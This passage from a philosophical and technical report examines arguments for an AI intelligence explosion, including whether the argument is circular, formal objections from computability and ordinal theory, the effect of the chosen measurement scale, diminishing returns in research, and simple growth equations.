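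Zhang and colleagues describe a program that obtains its own complete text, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the outcome and writes a modified version, which then does the same. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs can exist. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a system must be able to reproduce itself if it can make any prescribed change to any part of its code while leaving the rest as it was. It has to reproduce the parts it leaves alone, and if the prescribed change is to alter nothing, it has to reproduce the whole. Because a finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself as one of its parts, the system must store a coded description of itself and a mechanism that expands the description into the full text.

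This proof depends on assumptions that exclude most of the ways an AI system is likely to improve. It assumes that nobody gives the system its own code, although a laboratory could let an agent open the relevant files. It also assumes that changes do not come from blind variation, although that is how evolution produced human intelligence. These assumptions rule out some of the methods Chalmers proposed in his reply to Aleksander.

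The theorem is also about the power to rewrite everything, which is much more than improvement requires. A system that could alter only its own training data would lack this power but might still get better every year. A system that had the power could also use it badly, and Zhang and colleagues state that crossing the threshold does not guarantee better performance. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement, so even a fully introspective system would have to rely on limited tests.

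Zhang and colleagues judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". The models have some information about their own abilities, but they predict their own behaviour poorly and detect their own errors unreliably, and their self-improvement levels off after a few rounds. The levelling off might be due to a missing capacity for introspection or to *model collapse*, in which models that learn from the output of earlier models lose variety from one generation to the next. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that model collapse would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself, so the levelling off is poor evidence for a threshold of introspection in particular.

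An explosion can proceed through new machines instead of self-modification. A designer that builds a different kind of machine needs to know about that machine, and self-knowledge matters only as far as the two are alike. When they are alike, self-knowledge should help, because a system that can locate its own weaknesses knows better what to change in the next version. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether this benefit would appear abruptly at some threshold or increase gradually as the system's self-knowledge becomes more accurate.

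## Testing the argument for circularity

If the ability that grows is the ability to design successors, each machine in the series must be a better designer than its maker. We still need to know what it designs better. "Chess programs" would be an informative answer, because we can check whether a chess program has improved without knowing anything about its designer. "Designers" would be less helpful, because we would then have to ask what those designers design better.

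Chalmers leaves room for both answers. His example of G is programming ability, which is not circular. But later in the paper he mentions "design capacities" as self-amplifying abilities without saying what the designs are for.

### Three meanings of "circular"

People who call the argument circular may be complaining about a definition, an argument or a process.

A *circular definition* uses the term it defines. If a dictionary defined "good designer" as "someone who designs good designers", the definition would not help readers who didn't already know what a good designer was.

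A *circular argument* has a premise that nobody would accept without already accepting the conclusion. An example is the argument that machines will keep improving because each generation will be better than the last. The conclusion follows, but the premise gives a doubter no new reason to believe it. The conclusion of every valid proof follows from its premises, so that alone doesn't make a proof circular. An argument passes the test for circularity if someone still undecided about the conclusion could find evidence for the premises. Strict tracking passes if G is programming ability, because researchers could measure, long before any explosion, whether machines that program 10 per cent better also build machines that program at least 10 per cent better.

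A *causal loop* is a process whose products help to run it again, and it is not illogical. Compilers, which are programs that translate code into instructions for a processor, provide an example. Programmers often write the compiler for a language in that same language and use the existing version to compile the next one. This works because each version exists before the one it compiles, and because the programmers produced the first version by other means. A lathe that cuts parts for a more accurate lathe is part of the same kind of loop.

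So does the software version of recursive self-improvement that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. Ord gives the small examples of AI systems that have found better methods for training neural networks and a more efficient algorithm for matrix multiplication, which is a large part of their computation.

A loop can repeat without bringing further improvement. Suppose programmers write a new compiler that produces faster programs. They compile it with the old one, so the new compiler still runs slowly. They then use it to compile its own code, and get a compiler that runs faster. Repeating this step normally gives an identical result, and compiler builders use this as a check for errors. Any further gain would require new ideas in the code, which compiling does not supply. Calling the process circular does not settle the factual question of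 whether AI systems can supply such ideas for their successors.

### Defining design ability through itself

A chain of three machines is enough to show the problem with a circular definition. The two derivations that follow are original to this report.

Suppose that machine A can build only machine B, that B can build only machine C, and that C can build only copies of itself. Chalmers starts with an ability G and defines G′ in terms of it. Now suppose somebody leaves out the starting point and says that G simply is design ability, so that G(x) is the highest G among the systems x can create. For the three machines this gives:

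- G(C) = G(C), because C can build only copies of itself.
- G(B) = G(C), because B can build only C.
- G(A) = G(B), because A can build only B.

All three machines have the same G, but nothing determines what it is. It could be 1 for all of them, or 500. The same is true of any collection of machines in which each can build at least one machine, because the definition holds whenever they all have the same number.

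The definition also prevents any machine from having a higher G than its maker. If x can create y, then G(x) is the highest value in a group that includes G(y), so it cannot be lower than G(y). This remains true in more complicated cases. For example, if A and B could copy themselves too, the values of G for A, B and C could be 9, 5 and 2, but not 2, 5 and 9.

Under the circular definition, G and G′ are the same number. Strict tracking therefore holds automatically, since a machine with 10 per cent more G has 10 per cent more G′. But Chalmers also needs takeoff, the condition that human G′ is greater than human G, which is impossible if the two are equal.

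Counting generations would give the definition definite values, but by that measure every machine in the chain is a worse designer than its maker. Let D(x) be the largest number of generations of new machines, not counting copies, that can still follow from x. C can build nothing new, so D(C) is 0. D(B) is 1 and D(A) is 2. The value falls by one at each step because each new machine is itself one of the generations counted for its maker.

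A chain that never ends has no rank. Suppose D were 1,000 for the first machine in such a chain. D would fall by at least 1 with each new machine, so the chain would end within 1,000 steps, at a machine that could build nothing new. The same reasoning rules out every other finite number. If we set D to infinity instead, every machine in the chain gets the same value, so none counts as a better designer than another. The count is therefore useless for an endless series, which is what the explosion argument is about.

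A definition can refer to itself and still work if something outside it fixes the values. Mathematicians define the factorial of a whole number n as n times the factorial of n − 1, and add that the factorial of 0 is 1. Without that starting value, the factorial of 3 could be 6 or 60.

An outside task can do the same for design ability. Suppose that A, B and C score 10, 20 and 40 on a programming test, and that a machine's value is its own score plus half the value of the best machine it can build. C's value is then 40 plus half its own value, or 80. B's is 20 + 40 = 60, and A's is 10 + 30 = 40. The definition still refers to itself, but the values are definite and rise from maker to successor. Some experimenters likewise score a coding agent by how its descendants perform on an outside test.

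Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is not circular, since we can tell whether a machine surpasses people at chess or mathematics without knowing what it can build.

### A dilemma

Anyone who puts forward an ability-explosion argument has to say whether the ability is an independent task, such as programming, or design itself.

If ability is measured by a task independent of design, the claim that greater ability brings greater design capacity is an empirical premise that may be false, as it is for chess.

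Von Neumann's idea of a critical size is also an empirical claim. Yampolskiy (2015) quotes him as saying that above this size, the building of machines by machines can become "explosive", if properly arranged. By size, von Neumann meant a machine's complexity. One can estimate this without looking at what the machine will build, for instance by counting its parts, so the claim isn't circular. But someone still has to find the critical size and the proper arrangement, and a more complex machine isn't necessarily better at anything useful.

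Aleksander questioned the empirical premise in the 2012 symposium. According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012), he thought that designing an AI that can design machines as well as people can design it is much harder than Chalmers imagines, and that more intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design capacity. This objection makes sense only if intelligence and design capacity are different things.

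The step is safe when the task is design itself. If a better designer just means one that designs better designers, then better designers design better designers by definition. But the conclusion is then only about designing designers. A series of machines could continue forever, each designing a better designer, without any of them proving a theorem or finding a drug. Such machines may also be good at mathematics, but that is a claim about an independent task and needs evidence.

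The argument looks stronger than it is when a speaker switches between two meanings of "better AI." "A better AI designer designs better AI" is hard to dispute if "better AI" means AI that is better at designing AI, but the audience may take it to mean AI that is better at everything.

### The superteacher

The superteacher parody is a useful test case because most people know something about teaching. Chalmers called it one of the most interesting responses he had come across.

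We can also ask what the teachers in this argument are better at teaching. If the answer is French, a better teacher is one whose pupils end up speaking better French, which an examiner can check. But a person who teaches children French unusually well may be a poor trainer of French teachers, because patience and humour are hard to pass on. If the answer is teaching itself, a better teacher is one whose pupils become better teachers of teachers, which doesn't require anyone in the series to learn any French.

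Chalmers questioned the parody's factual premises and did not object that it was circular. He doubted that gains in teaching are passed on in proportion, and he thought it unclear that anybody could train the first superteacher, since the methods we have produce ordinary teachers. This seems the right diagnosis if the subject being taught is French, because the argument is then implausible in its premises but not circular.

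The parody therefore does not refute Good's argument, because the corresponding premises about machines could still be true. A teacher has to work with the brain a pupil already has, whereas an engineer can give a new machine more memory or a different structure. But the parody does show that "teaching teachers is a teaching activity" does not establish that the gains continue, so "designing machines is an intellectual activity" can't establish it either.

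The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has used a similar example, in which a person with an IQ of 300 must raise another person's IQ from 300 to 350. The blog post *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* replies that the example sounds implausible only because the step is so large. If the teacher could produce a student with an IQ of 301, repeating this 50 times would produce one with an IQ of 350.

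This reply is nearly circular. Small steps are enough if they can be repeated, but the two sides disagree about whether they can be repeated. McDermott's objection applies here too, because if the gains halve each time, no student will ever reach 302.

### Premises that restate the conclusion

Thorstad accuses two defenders of the explosion, Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, of restating in other words what they need to prove. Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that AI is likely to become superintelligent quickly.

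Chalmers wrote that 10 per cent increases in intelligence-related abilities are likely to lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and so to increases of significantly more than 10 per cent in the next generation. Thorstad complains that this sentence restates the proportionality thesis. The sentence claims more than the thesis, which requires only proportionate increases, and it gives breakthroughs as the cause. But Chalmers gives no reason to expect breakthroughs of the necessary size, so anyone who doubts the thesis will doubt the sentence too. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the whole argument is circular, because Chalmers goes on to offer some evidence.

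Chalmers's evidence is a comparison between Turing and an average person, who supposedly differ only a little in design capacity. Thorstad objects that Chalmers equivocates between intelligence and design capacity. In his view, plenty of people alive at the time surpassed Turing in intelligence but could not have come close to him as designers of intelligent machines.

Chalmers could avoid this by talking about design capacity throughout. Thorstad replies that the difference between Turing and an average person would then no longer be obviously small, since Turing's designs are themselves evidence that it was very large. Judging people's design capacity by their designs makes the test circular, because a large difference in designs will always count as a large difference in capacity. The example can then never show that a small difference in capacity has large effects. To show that, we would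 have to measure the designers' capacity in some other way. Thorstad adds that Turing's machines may have had no design capacity at all, in which case the example provides no evidence about a second generation of designers.

Bostrom gives five reasons for thinking that AI will remain easy to improve during a period of sustained growth. Thorstad treats two of them as restatements of the hope behind the singularity hypothesis. One is that a single clever software insight might produce superintelligence. The other is that AI systems might come to rely mainly on general reasoning, apply it to improving themselves, and then progress rapidly. Thorstad objects that Bostrom has no evidence that either is likely.

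The word "restatement" fits the suggestion about general reasoning better, because it assumes that a system which reasons well in general will also be good at improving AI, and this is the step in dispute. The software insight is a separate route to superintelligence, since one human programmer could have it without a series of machines. Bostrom offers no evidence for this route, which is a weakness but doesn't make the argument circular. Thorstad doesn't make this complaint about Bostrom's other three reasons, which concern simulated brains, larger stocks of knowledge and better hardware. He finds these developments plausible but thinks they are too weak to cause an explosion.

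### Bringsjord's objection from computability

In the derivations above, the definition of design ability rules out a machine that exceeds its maker. Two published objections reach a similar result from definitions of intelligence that are not circular.

Bringsjord's objection uses *computability theory*, which classifies machines by the problems they could solve with unlimited time and memory. Ordinary computers can solve only problems that a Turing machine, Turing's mathematical model of a computer, can solve. No Turing machine can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine for every possible program whether it will eventually stop, but a hypothetical "super-Turing" machine could. Bringsjord takes superintelligence to require a super-Turing machine, which no ordinary machine could create, and concludes that a series that begins with ordinary AI can never reach superintelligence.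 He argued separately that humans are in the super-Turing class and AI is not, which would mean that AI can never reach even human level.

Chalmers's reply about mice and Einstein shows how coarse this measure is. A 1980s home computer and a modern supercomputer count as equally intelligent, because each could run the other's programs given enough memory and time. Nearly all machines therefore get the same value, as they did under the circular definition, and the measure doesn't capture any growth in ability that matters to us.

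Chalmers had three further replies:

- The theory rules out only a limited kind of creation, in which a machine uses its own internal resources and exchanges digital signals. If nature contains processes that no computer can imitate, an ordinary machine that could manipulate them might assemble a super-Turing machine.
- Bringsjord gave no argument in his commentary that human beings are super-Turing. Elsewhere he had relied on arguments from Gödel's theorem, which Chalmers thinks fail.
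- If human brains do make use of such natural processes, engineers might be able to use the same processes in an AI.

Bringsjord was also to argue the negative side in a planned debate book. The draft of the other side, *Will AI Succeed?*, points out that the proof about the halting problem is generally accepted, but no proof that thinking is non-computable is. So Bringsjord's conclusion about human-level AI depends on a disputed assumption about human beings, though the lack of an accepted proof does not show that thinking is computable.

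### Alexander's ordinal theorem

The mathematician Samuel Alexander takes a more refined approach in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*. He uses *ordinals*, which continue the whole numbers into the infinite. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω (omega), then ω + 1, and there is no last ordinal.

Some programs can stand for ordinals. A program that outputs nothing stands for 0. If a program outputs only programs that stand for ordinals, it stands for the smallest ordinal greater than all of those. So a program that outputs only the program for 0 stands for 1, and a program that runs forever, outputting the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, stands for ω. Alexander thinks that naming larger and larger ordinals in this way takes pattern-matching, creativity and the ability to generalize. He takes all the programs that an agent knows to stand for ordinals, and defines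 the agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal greater than all the ordinals they stand for.

These agents are highly idealized. They have unlimited time, they know everything that follows logically from what they know, and a computer could list all their knowledge. The theorem is that if agent A knows the code of agent B, and also knows that B is truthful, then A is more intelligent than B. The proof runs roughly as follows:

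1. From B's code, A can obtain a program P that outputs every program B knows to stand for an ordinal.
2. Since A knows that B is truthful, A knows that all these programs really do stand for ordinals.
3. So A knows that P stands for an ordinal as well, and this ordinal is greater than every ordinal B can name.
4. A's intelligence must be greater than that ordinal, which is exactly B's level of intelligence. So A is more intelligent than B.

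Alexander applies this to design by arguing that a machine which designs another presumably knows its code, and presumably makes it truthful about mathematics.

Alexander also derives the result that there can be no endless chain of agents in which each knows the code and the truthfulness of the next. The agents' ordinals would have to decrease forever, which ordinals cannot do. Counting the generations still to come fails for an endless chain for the same reason. This result does not involve intelligence, so a critic who rejects Alexander's measure of intelligence still has to accept it. But it allows chains of any finite length, including the 49 generations of the worked example.

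A laboratory has the complete code of its language model, but it cannot know that the model is truthful about mathematics, because such models make mistakes. What the model learns after its creation is a smaller problem. Alexander replies that at any given moment the model has made only finitely many observations, and that somebody could tell the designer what they were.

A deeper problem is that the theorem allows unlimited time. Under the theorem, a designer's abilities include everything it could eventually work out from its creation's code, whereas an ability explosion concerns what machines can do in the time they actually have. For example, someone with AlphaZero's program and endless paper and patience could carry out its calculations by hand and choose the same moves. In this sense AlphaZero's engineers can play chess as well as it does, but they would lose to it in any real tournament.

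The exception for designers who collaborate applies when two systems, S and T, each write part of a new machine U and keep that part secret from the other. U may then be more intelligent than both. Alexander compares this to the Knight–Darwin law in biology, according to which a line of organisms cannot reproduce asexually forever. Large teams build modern AI systems, so it must be common for no single person to know all the code. But if S read T's part and knew that U was truthful, the theorem would apply again. S would then count as more intelligent than U, even though it had not become any better at designing machines.

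Alexander does not rule out an explosion, but concludes only that it is "not a foregone conclusion" of sufficiently advanced AI. Given the assumptions, the theorem lends little support even to this modest conclusion.

Alexander makes another point that does not depend on the theorem. A master agent could spend eternity designing better and better agents while deliberately keeping each of them less intelligent than itself. On the ordinal scale, these agents could be at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the master at ω. Each is a full step above the one before, yet none reaches the master. If we measured intelligence with ordinary numbers, enough steps of a fixed size would exceed any level, and Alexander remarks that this has nothing to do with intelligence. Chalmers measures G with ordinary positive numbers, so part of the conclusion that G passes every level comes from his choice of scale.

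### Ways out of the circle

Avoiding the circle requires a measure of design ability that does not itself refer to design ability. One can test the successor on a fixed outside task, measure how much computation it needs to reach a fixed level of performance, or test the designer on a set of research tasks.

Suppose design ability is measured by a fixed outside task, such as chess. A system's design ability is then the strength of the best chess program it can build. Chalmers's condition that G′ is greater than G becomes the claim that people can build a machine that can build a better chess program than people can build directly. This claim is definite and not circular. But it leaves open whether the series continues, because the resulting chess program may be unable to design anything. Finding out would require giving each successor the same design assignment as its maker.

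A test with 100 questions cannot record a hundredfold improvement by a system that already answers half of them. Chess ratings have no such ceiling, and Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy at Princeton University, has used them to cast doubt on an ability explosion. Computers' ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing capacity and the performance of algorithms grew exponentially. Machine design might follow the same pattern. Thorstad cites a survey that also found it in Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

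But chess ratings are a logarithmic scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. So a steady rise in ratings is exponential growth in the odds against a fixed opponent. Anyone who says that one chess program is "proportionately" better than another has to choose between ratings and odds as the measure. If they choose odds only because odds show an explosion, they have assumed what they wanted to prove.

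**Computation for a fixed performance.** This measure compares how much computation successive designs need to reach the same performance. If one design reaches a certain chess rating with 1,000 units of computation and the next reaches it with 500, the second is twice as efficient, and we don't have to define "twice as good at chess" to say so. The better method of multiplying matrices is a gain of this sort, because it produces the same answer with less work. Thorstad describes a similar measure for research, the amount of input needed to produce a fixed output.

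This solves the problem of scale, but a more efficient machine isn't necessarily more able. It may do the same work with a thousandth of the computation and still be unable to do anything new. Its owners could use the saved computation to run a larger machine, but someone would have to show that the larger machine was more able, and also better at designing. The reduction in computation at any given level of performance is also limited, because every task requires some computation.

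One can also test the designer directly on tasks that AI researchers do, such as speeding up a given piece of code, finding the fault that ruined a training run, or training a small model to reach a certain score. Each task has its own rule for checking success, so the measure is not circular. The tasks are also closer to designing than chess is, and a machine and its successor can take the same test.

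Success on the tasks does not prove that a system can build a better successor. The tasks may leave out the hardest part of research, such as deciding which of a hundred ideas deserves an expensive experiment, because nobody can say in advance which choice is right. They are also drawn from problems that people have met in their research, and later machines may face different ones.

The most informative test would have systems both perform the research tasks and build successors. G would be a system's score on the tasks, and G′ the highest score of any system it could build. Researchers could then measure both and test Chalmers's two conditions. If systems with 10 per cent higher scores built successors with scores at least 10 per cent higher, that would be evidence for strict tracking over the range of scores in the experiment. It would leave open whether the same held for machines far above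 that range.

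## Checking whether the growth is unbounded

Suppose researchers run such a test on four generations of machines and find success rates of 90, 99, 99.9 and 99.99 per cent. The gains get smaller every time, and no later machine can score above 100. But the same results mean that the machines fail once in every 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tasks. Measured by tasks per failure, each machine is ten times as good as its maker, and this measure has no upper limit. We therefore have to choose a measure before we can ask how much each machine improves on its maker and how long the improvement takes.

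### The choice of scale

Engineers often use a third measure, the number of nines in the success rate, which is 1, 2, 3 and 4 for these machines. It equals the base-10 logarithm of the number of tasks per failure.

Strict tracking holds on only one of these scales, just as the argument about intelligence worked on an ordinary scale but not on a logarithmic one. It holds for tasks per failure, where the second machine has ten times as much G as the first (100 against 10) and ten times as much G′ (1,000 against 100). It fails for nines, where the second machine has twice as much G (2 against 1) but only one and a half times as much G′ (3 against 2). It also fails for success rates, where G rises by 10 per cent and G′ by less than 1 per cent.

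Despite this failure, the number of nines rises by one in every generation and eventually passes every finite level. Strict tracking guarantees unbounded growth, but growth can be unbounded without it.

Ord calls two measures *similar* if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. Tasks per failure and nines are similar, but success rates are not similar to either. If one measure blows up in finite time, so does any similar measure, because if a quantity passes every finite level before a certain date, so does its logarithm. Similar measures can still grow at different rates. If each generation takes a year, tasks per failure grow exponentially and nines grow linearly. So it makes little sense to ask whether AI is improving exponentially without naming a measure, but the question of whether it will blow up has the same answer for a large family of measures.

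Some infinities are harmless. If the number of tasks per failure became infinite next March, the machine would have stopped failing at those tasks, which is neither paradoxical nor physically impossible. Ord compares this with a *coordinate singularity* in physics, an infinity that comes only from how something is measured. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact.

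A widely used measure of AI progress behaves in a similar way. A model's *time horizon*, published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake for each minute the task would take a person, it will complete a 69-minute task about half the time. If the chance falls to 0.1 per cent, its time horizon rises to about eleven and a half hours. An infinite time horizon would mean only that the model never failed at tasks of this kind. Ord notes that the model might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples, and that another system might do much harder tasks with much less computation.

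Chess ratings are logarithms of odds. Princeton CITP uses the steady rise in computers' ratings to estimate how machine intelligence might grow. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponential increases in a machine's intelligence bring only linear increases in its performance as a designer. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Over T years, it grows roughly as T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

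This estimate depends on measuring the designer's performance in something like rating points. Measured in odds, the strength of chess programs grew exponentially, as did the computing power that went into them, so strength is a power of computing power. If we replace the logarithm with a power, intelligence grows more slowly than exponentially when the exponent is below 1 and becomes infinite in a finite time when it is above 1. We can't tell from the history of chess whether a designer's performance is more like a rating or more like odds, so we can't use that history to decide between these outcomes.

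Thorstad raises the opposite difficulty for those who expect an explosion. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years. Anyone who accepts this figure has to explain what kind of intelligence it measures, and why more of it should bring proportionately more design ability or the impressive powers that people expect of a superintelligence. This demand is reasonable because we can often find a scale on which strict tracking holds, but even a hundredfold rise on that scale may make little practical difference. For example, a machine whose success rate rises from 99 to 99.99 per cent improves a hundredfold when measured by tasks per failure.

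### Gains that shrink

Once we fix a scale, the size of the steps is a factual question. Chalmers considers a percentage version of the halving series, with gains of 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. The product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … is about 1.21, so the endless series adds only about 21 per cent in total.

Gains might shrink in this way because, as Ramez Naam points out in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, many problems get harder much faster than they get larger. Even the fastest approximate methods for simulating molecules take time proportional to N², where N is the size of the problem. If designing minds is similar, a mind that is twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design.

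Naam gave two versions of the calculation, and Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the original. In it, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can design a new AI only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. If the team is at level 1, the AI is at level 2 and the machine it designs is at √2, or about 1.41. But by the same square-root rule, a team at level 1 could only have built a machine at level 1, so the AI at level 2 should not exist. Gwern also points out that an AI could always "design" an equally intelligent one by copying itself.

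In the updated version, the gains shrink but never turn into losses. The AI designs a machine 40 per cent more intelligent than itself, the next gain is 19 per cent, and later machines approach twice the first AI's level. These figures fit the rule that a designer at level I can build a machine at level 2√I. The team at level 1 builds the first AI at level 2, and its successors are at about 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, approaching 4 without reaching it. Strict tracking fails because doubling the designer's level raises the level of its design by only 41 per cent.

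The height of the ceiling depends heavily on how fast the difficulty grows. Suppose the difficulty grows as the level raised to the power p, and the team can again build a machine twice as intelligent as itself. The series then levels off at 2^(p/(p−1)) times the team's level. This is 4 times if p is 2, 8 times if p is 1.5, 64 times if p is 1.2, and 2,048 times if p is 1.1. Naam concludes that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty grows linearly or very nearly so. This is correct if a takeoff must continue forever, but most people would call it an explosion if the series stopped at 2,048 times the level of its human designers.

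Gwern objects that the calculation holds computing resources fixed, though a capable machine might obtain more of them. If difficulty grows as the square of the level, doubling the level takes four times the effort. A designer with twice the intelligence and twice the computing power could supply that effort, so intelligence could keep doubling as long as computing power doubled with it. Ten generations would need about a thousand times as much computing power as the first. The explosion could then overcome this one kind of diminishing returns, but it would depend on chip factories and power stations to support the added computing power.

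### McDermott's theorem

Naam's argument uses *computational complexity theory*, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. McDermott (2012) used the same theory for a more ambitious claim, stated informally in the report's title, that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, which would mean that checking a solution to some problems is much easier than finding one.

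In McDermott's formal version, a method is extendible only if each step produces a program that can quickly solve all problems up to a certain size in one of the hardest classes in NP, and this size increases with each step. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two defenders of the intelligence explosion, agreed that P probably differs from NP but replied that an explosion requires only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans, who cannot solve all those problems quickly either. Muehlhauser reported that McDermott accepted this rebuttal. The rebuttal does not address McDermott's other doubt, which is whether any known method can be extended far enough.

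Complexity theory is a poor guide to practical limits because many of its results concern exact solutions in the worst case. Even when nobody can solve a problem perfectly, one solver can be far better than another. In the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. But by 2007, as Gwern notes, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Chess and Go are also very hard in theory, but machines beat people at both.

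### The case for diminishing growth

Thorstad's case against the explosion begins with how much growth it requires. If intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad considers such claims extraordinary, and therefore asks for much stronger evidence than a demonstration that they are physically possible.

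The main positive evidence against unbounded growth is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the careless fish are caught early. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves, whoever works on them.

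Even in computer hardware, steady growth has required enormous increases in design effort. Under *Moore's law*, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years. But research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry made up for this with more labour and capital. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom instead took the regular doubling to result from roughly constant design effort, which would mean that a more intelligent designer could go faster.

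These figures refute Bostrom's reading, but they do not rule out an explosion. They show that growth can continue for decades while ideas get harder to find, if effort rises fast enough. In an explosion, the improving machines would supply the extra effort themselves. Whether that would be enough depends on how fast ideas get harder to find compared with how fast the machines' ability grows.

Thorstad adds that a single slow component can hold back an entire process. If a program takes ten hours and engineers can speed up everything except one hour's work, it will never run more than ten times as fast. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and electricity, and these are unlikely to become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them into the same area makes them harder to cool. We can't infer from these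 limits how far a process would surpass human abilities before it slowed down.

The political argument about AI risk led Sebastian Benthall to a similar doubt. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) starts from Bostrom's formula, in which the rate at which intelligence rises equals the effort put into improving it divided by *recalcitrance*, the system's resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two increases eventually cancel out, and intelligence rises by about the same amount every year. This growth is still unbounded, because it eventually passes every finite level, but it is not an explosion.

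Benthall then asks how a system could improve at prediction, which is part of most intelligent work. It could calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect. It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently choose better starting assumptions, because by definition these are whatever it assumes before it has any data. It could collect more data, but only by interacting with the world. Benthall concludes that a system that modifies only its own algorithms will not explode, and would mainly need faster hardware and better data to improve.

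This argument is persuasive for a program confined to one computer and a fixed set of data. But AI systems in a laboratory can run experiments and generate training material, and their owners buy new hardware. The limit of perfect accuracy may also be far away, because exact calculations of this kind are usually much too slow to carry out, and approximations can still improve a lot.

### Replies to the sceptics

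Chalmers answers the point about diminishing returns by distinguishing hill-climbing from "hill-leaping". A designer who makes only small improvements to an existing design climbs the nearest hill and gets stuck at the top. A more intelligent designer might see a different design and leap to a higher hill. Something like this happened when engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors, which improving tubes would never have produced. But we do not know how many higher hills there are, or how much more intelligence each leap takes, so the distinction explains how returns might stay high without showing that they will.

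Chalmers also argues that even if machines could not become much more intelligent than people, making them faster and more numerous might come close to superintelligence. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. Such a being would be enormously powerful, but it would not be an example of unbounded ability, because the geniuses could have done everything it does with more time.

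Yudkowsky argues that if each improvement in intelligence were much harder than the last, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones, and they did not. Gwern is less optimistic about the biological evidence but reaches a similar conclusion. Humans have 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as cats, but may not be that much more intelligent than other animals in absolute terms, so returns to brain size probably diminish. Yet the difference was enough for humans to take control of the planet.

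We can learn something from this evidence about how hard it is to improve a brain by natural selection. We can learn less from it about an explosion, which depends on feedback from product to designer, because people's larger brains did not make natural selection any better at designing brains.

Two recent papers defend a more modest conclusion. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that recursive self-improvement could credibly change AI systems' capabilities within a short time in ways that matter for safety. *Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson and a co-author, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying and much easier to defend. Anyone who takes this more modest position does not have to show that growth is unbounded, but still has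 to say how large and how fast a change would be enough.

### When difficulty and ability both rise

We can compare rising difficulty with rising ability by looking at how long each improvement takes. *Why AI may not foom* describes an improvement by two numbers, the factor by which it multiplies performance and the intellectual labour it requires. Suppose that every improvement raises ability by 10 per cent, that the first takes a month, and that a machine with twice the ability does the same work in half the time. The outcome then depends on how much more labour each improvement requires than the one before.

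| Extra labour for each new improvement | Time for ability to rise a hundredfold | If the series never stops |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | about 20 months | ability passes every finite level within 22 months |
| 10 per cent | 49 months | exponential growth |
| 20 per cent | about 64 years | growth slightly faster than a straight line |

In all three cases, ideas get harder to find and ability still grows without bound, but the time for a hundredfold rise ranges from under two years to most of a human lifetime. So evidence that research is getting harder does not settle the matter until we know how much harder it gets with each gain in ability.

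Economists often express such cases in one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is ability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a positive constant. The exponent r sets how strongly the rate depends on the level already reached. If r is 0, A rises in a straight line. If r is ½, it grows roughly as the square of time, and if r is 1, it grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, it blows up, reaching infinity in a finite time. The earlier example, 1/(10 − t), solves the equation when r is 2 and k is 1. In the rows of the table, r is about 1.5, 1 and 0.1.

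Where r comes from is easiest to see in a model of software research that Ord traces to the economist Charles Jones. Here A is the efficiency of AI software, and the model is

dA/dt = k × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate more work or get in each other's way more. The exponent β is higher when good ideas run out faster. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the systems' efficiency doubles the labour, so L is proportional to A. Replacing L with A and adding the exponents gives r = 1 + λ − β.

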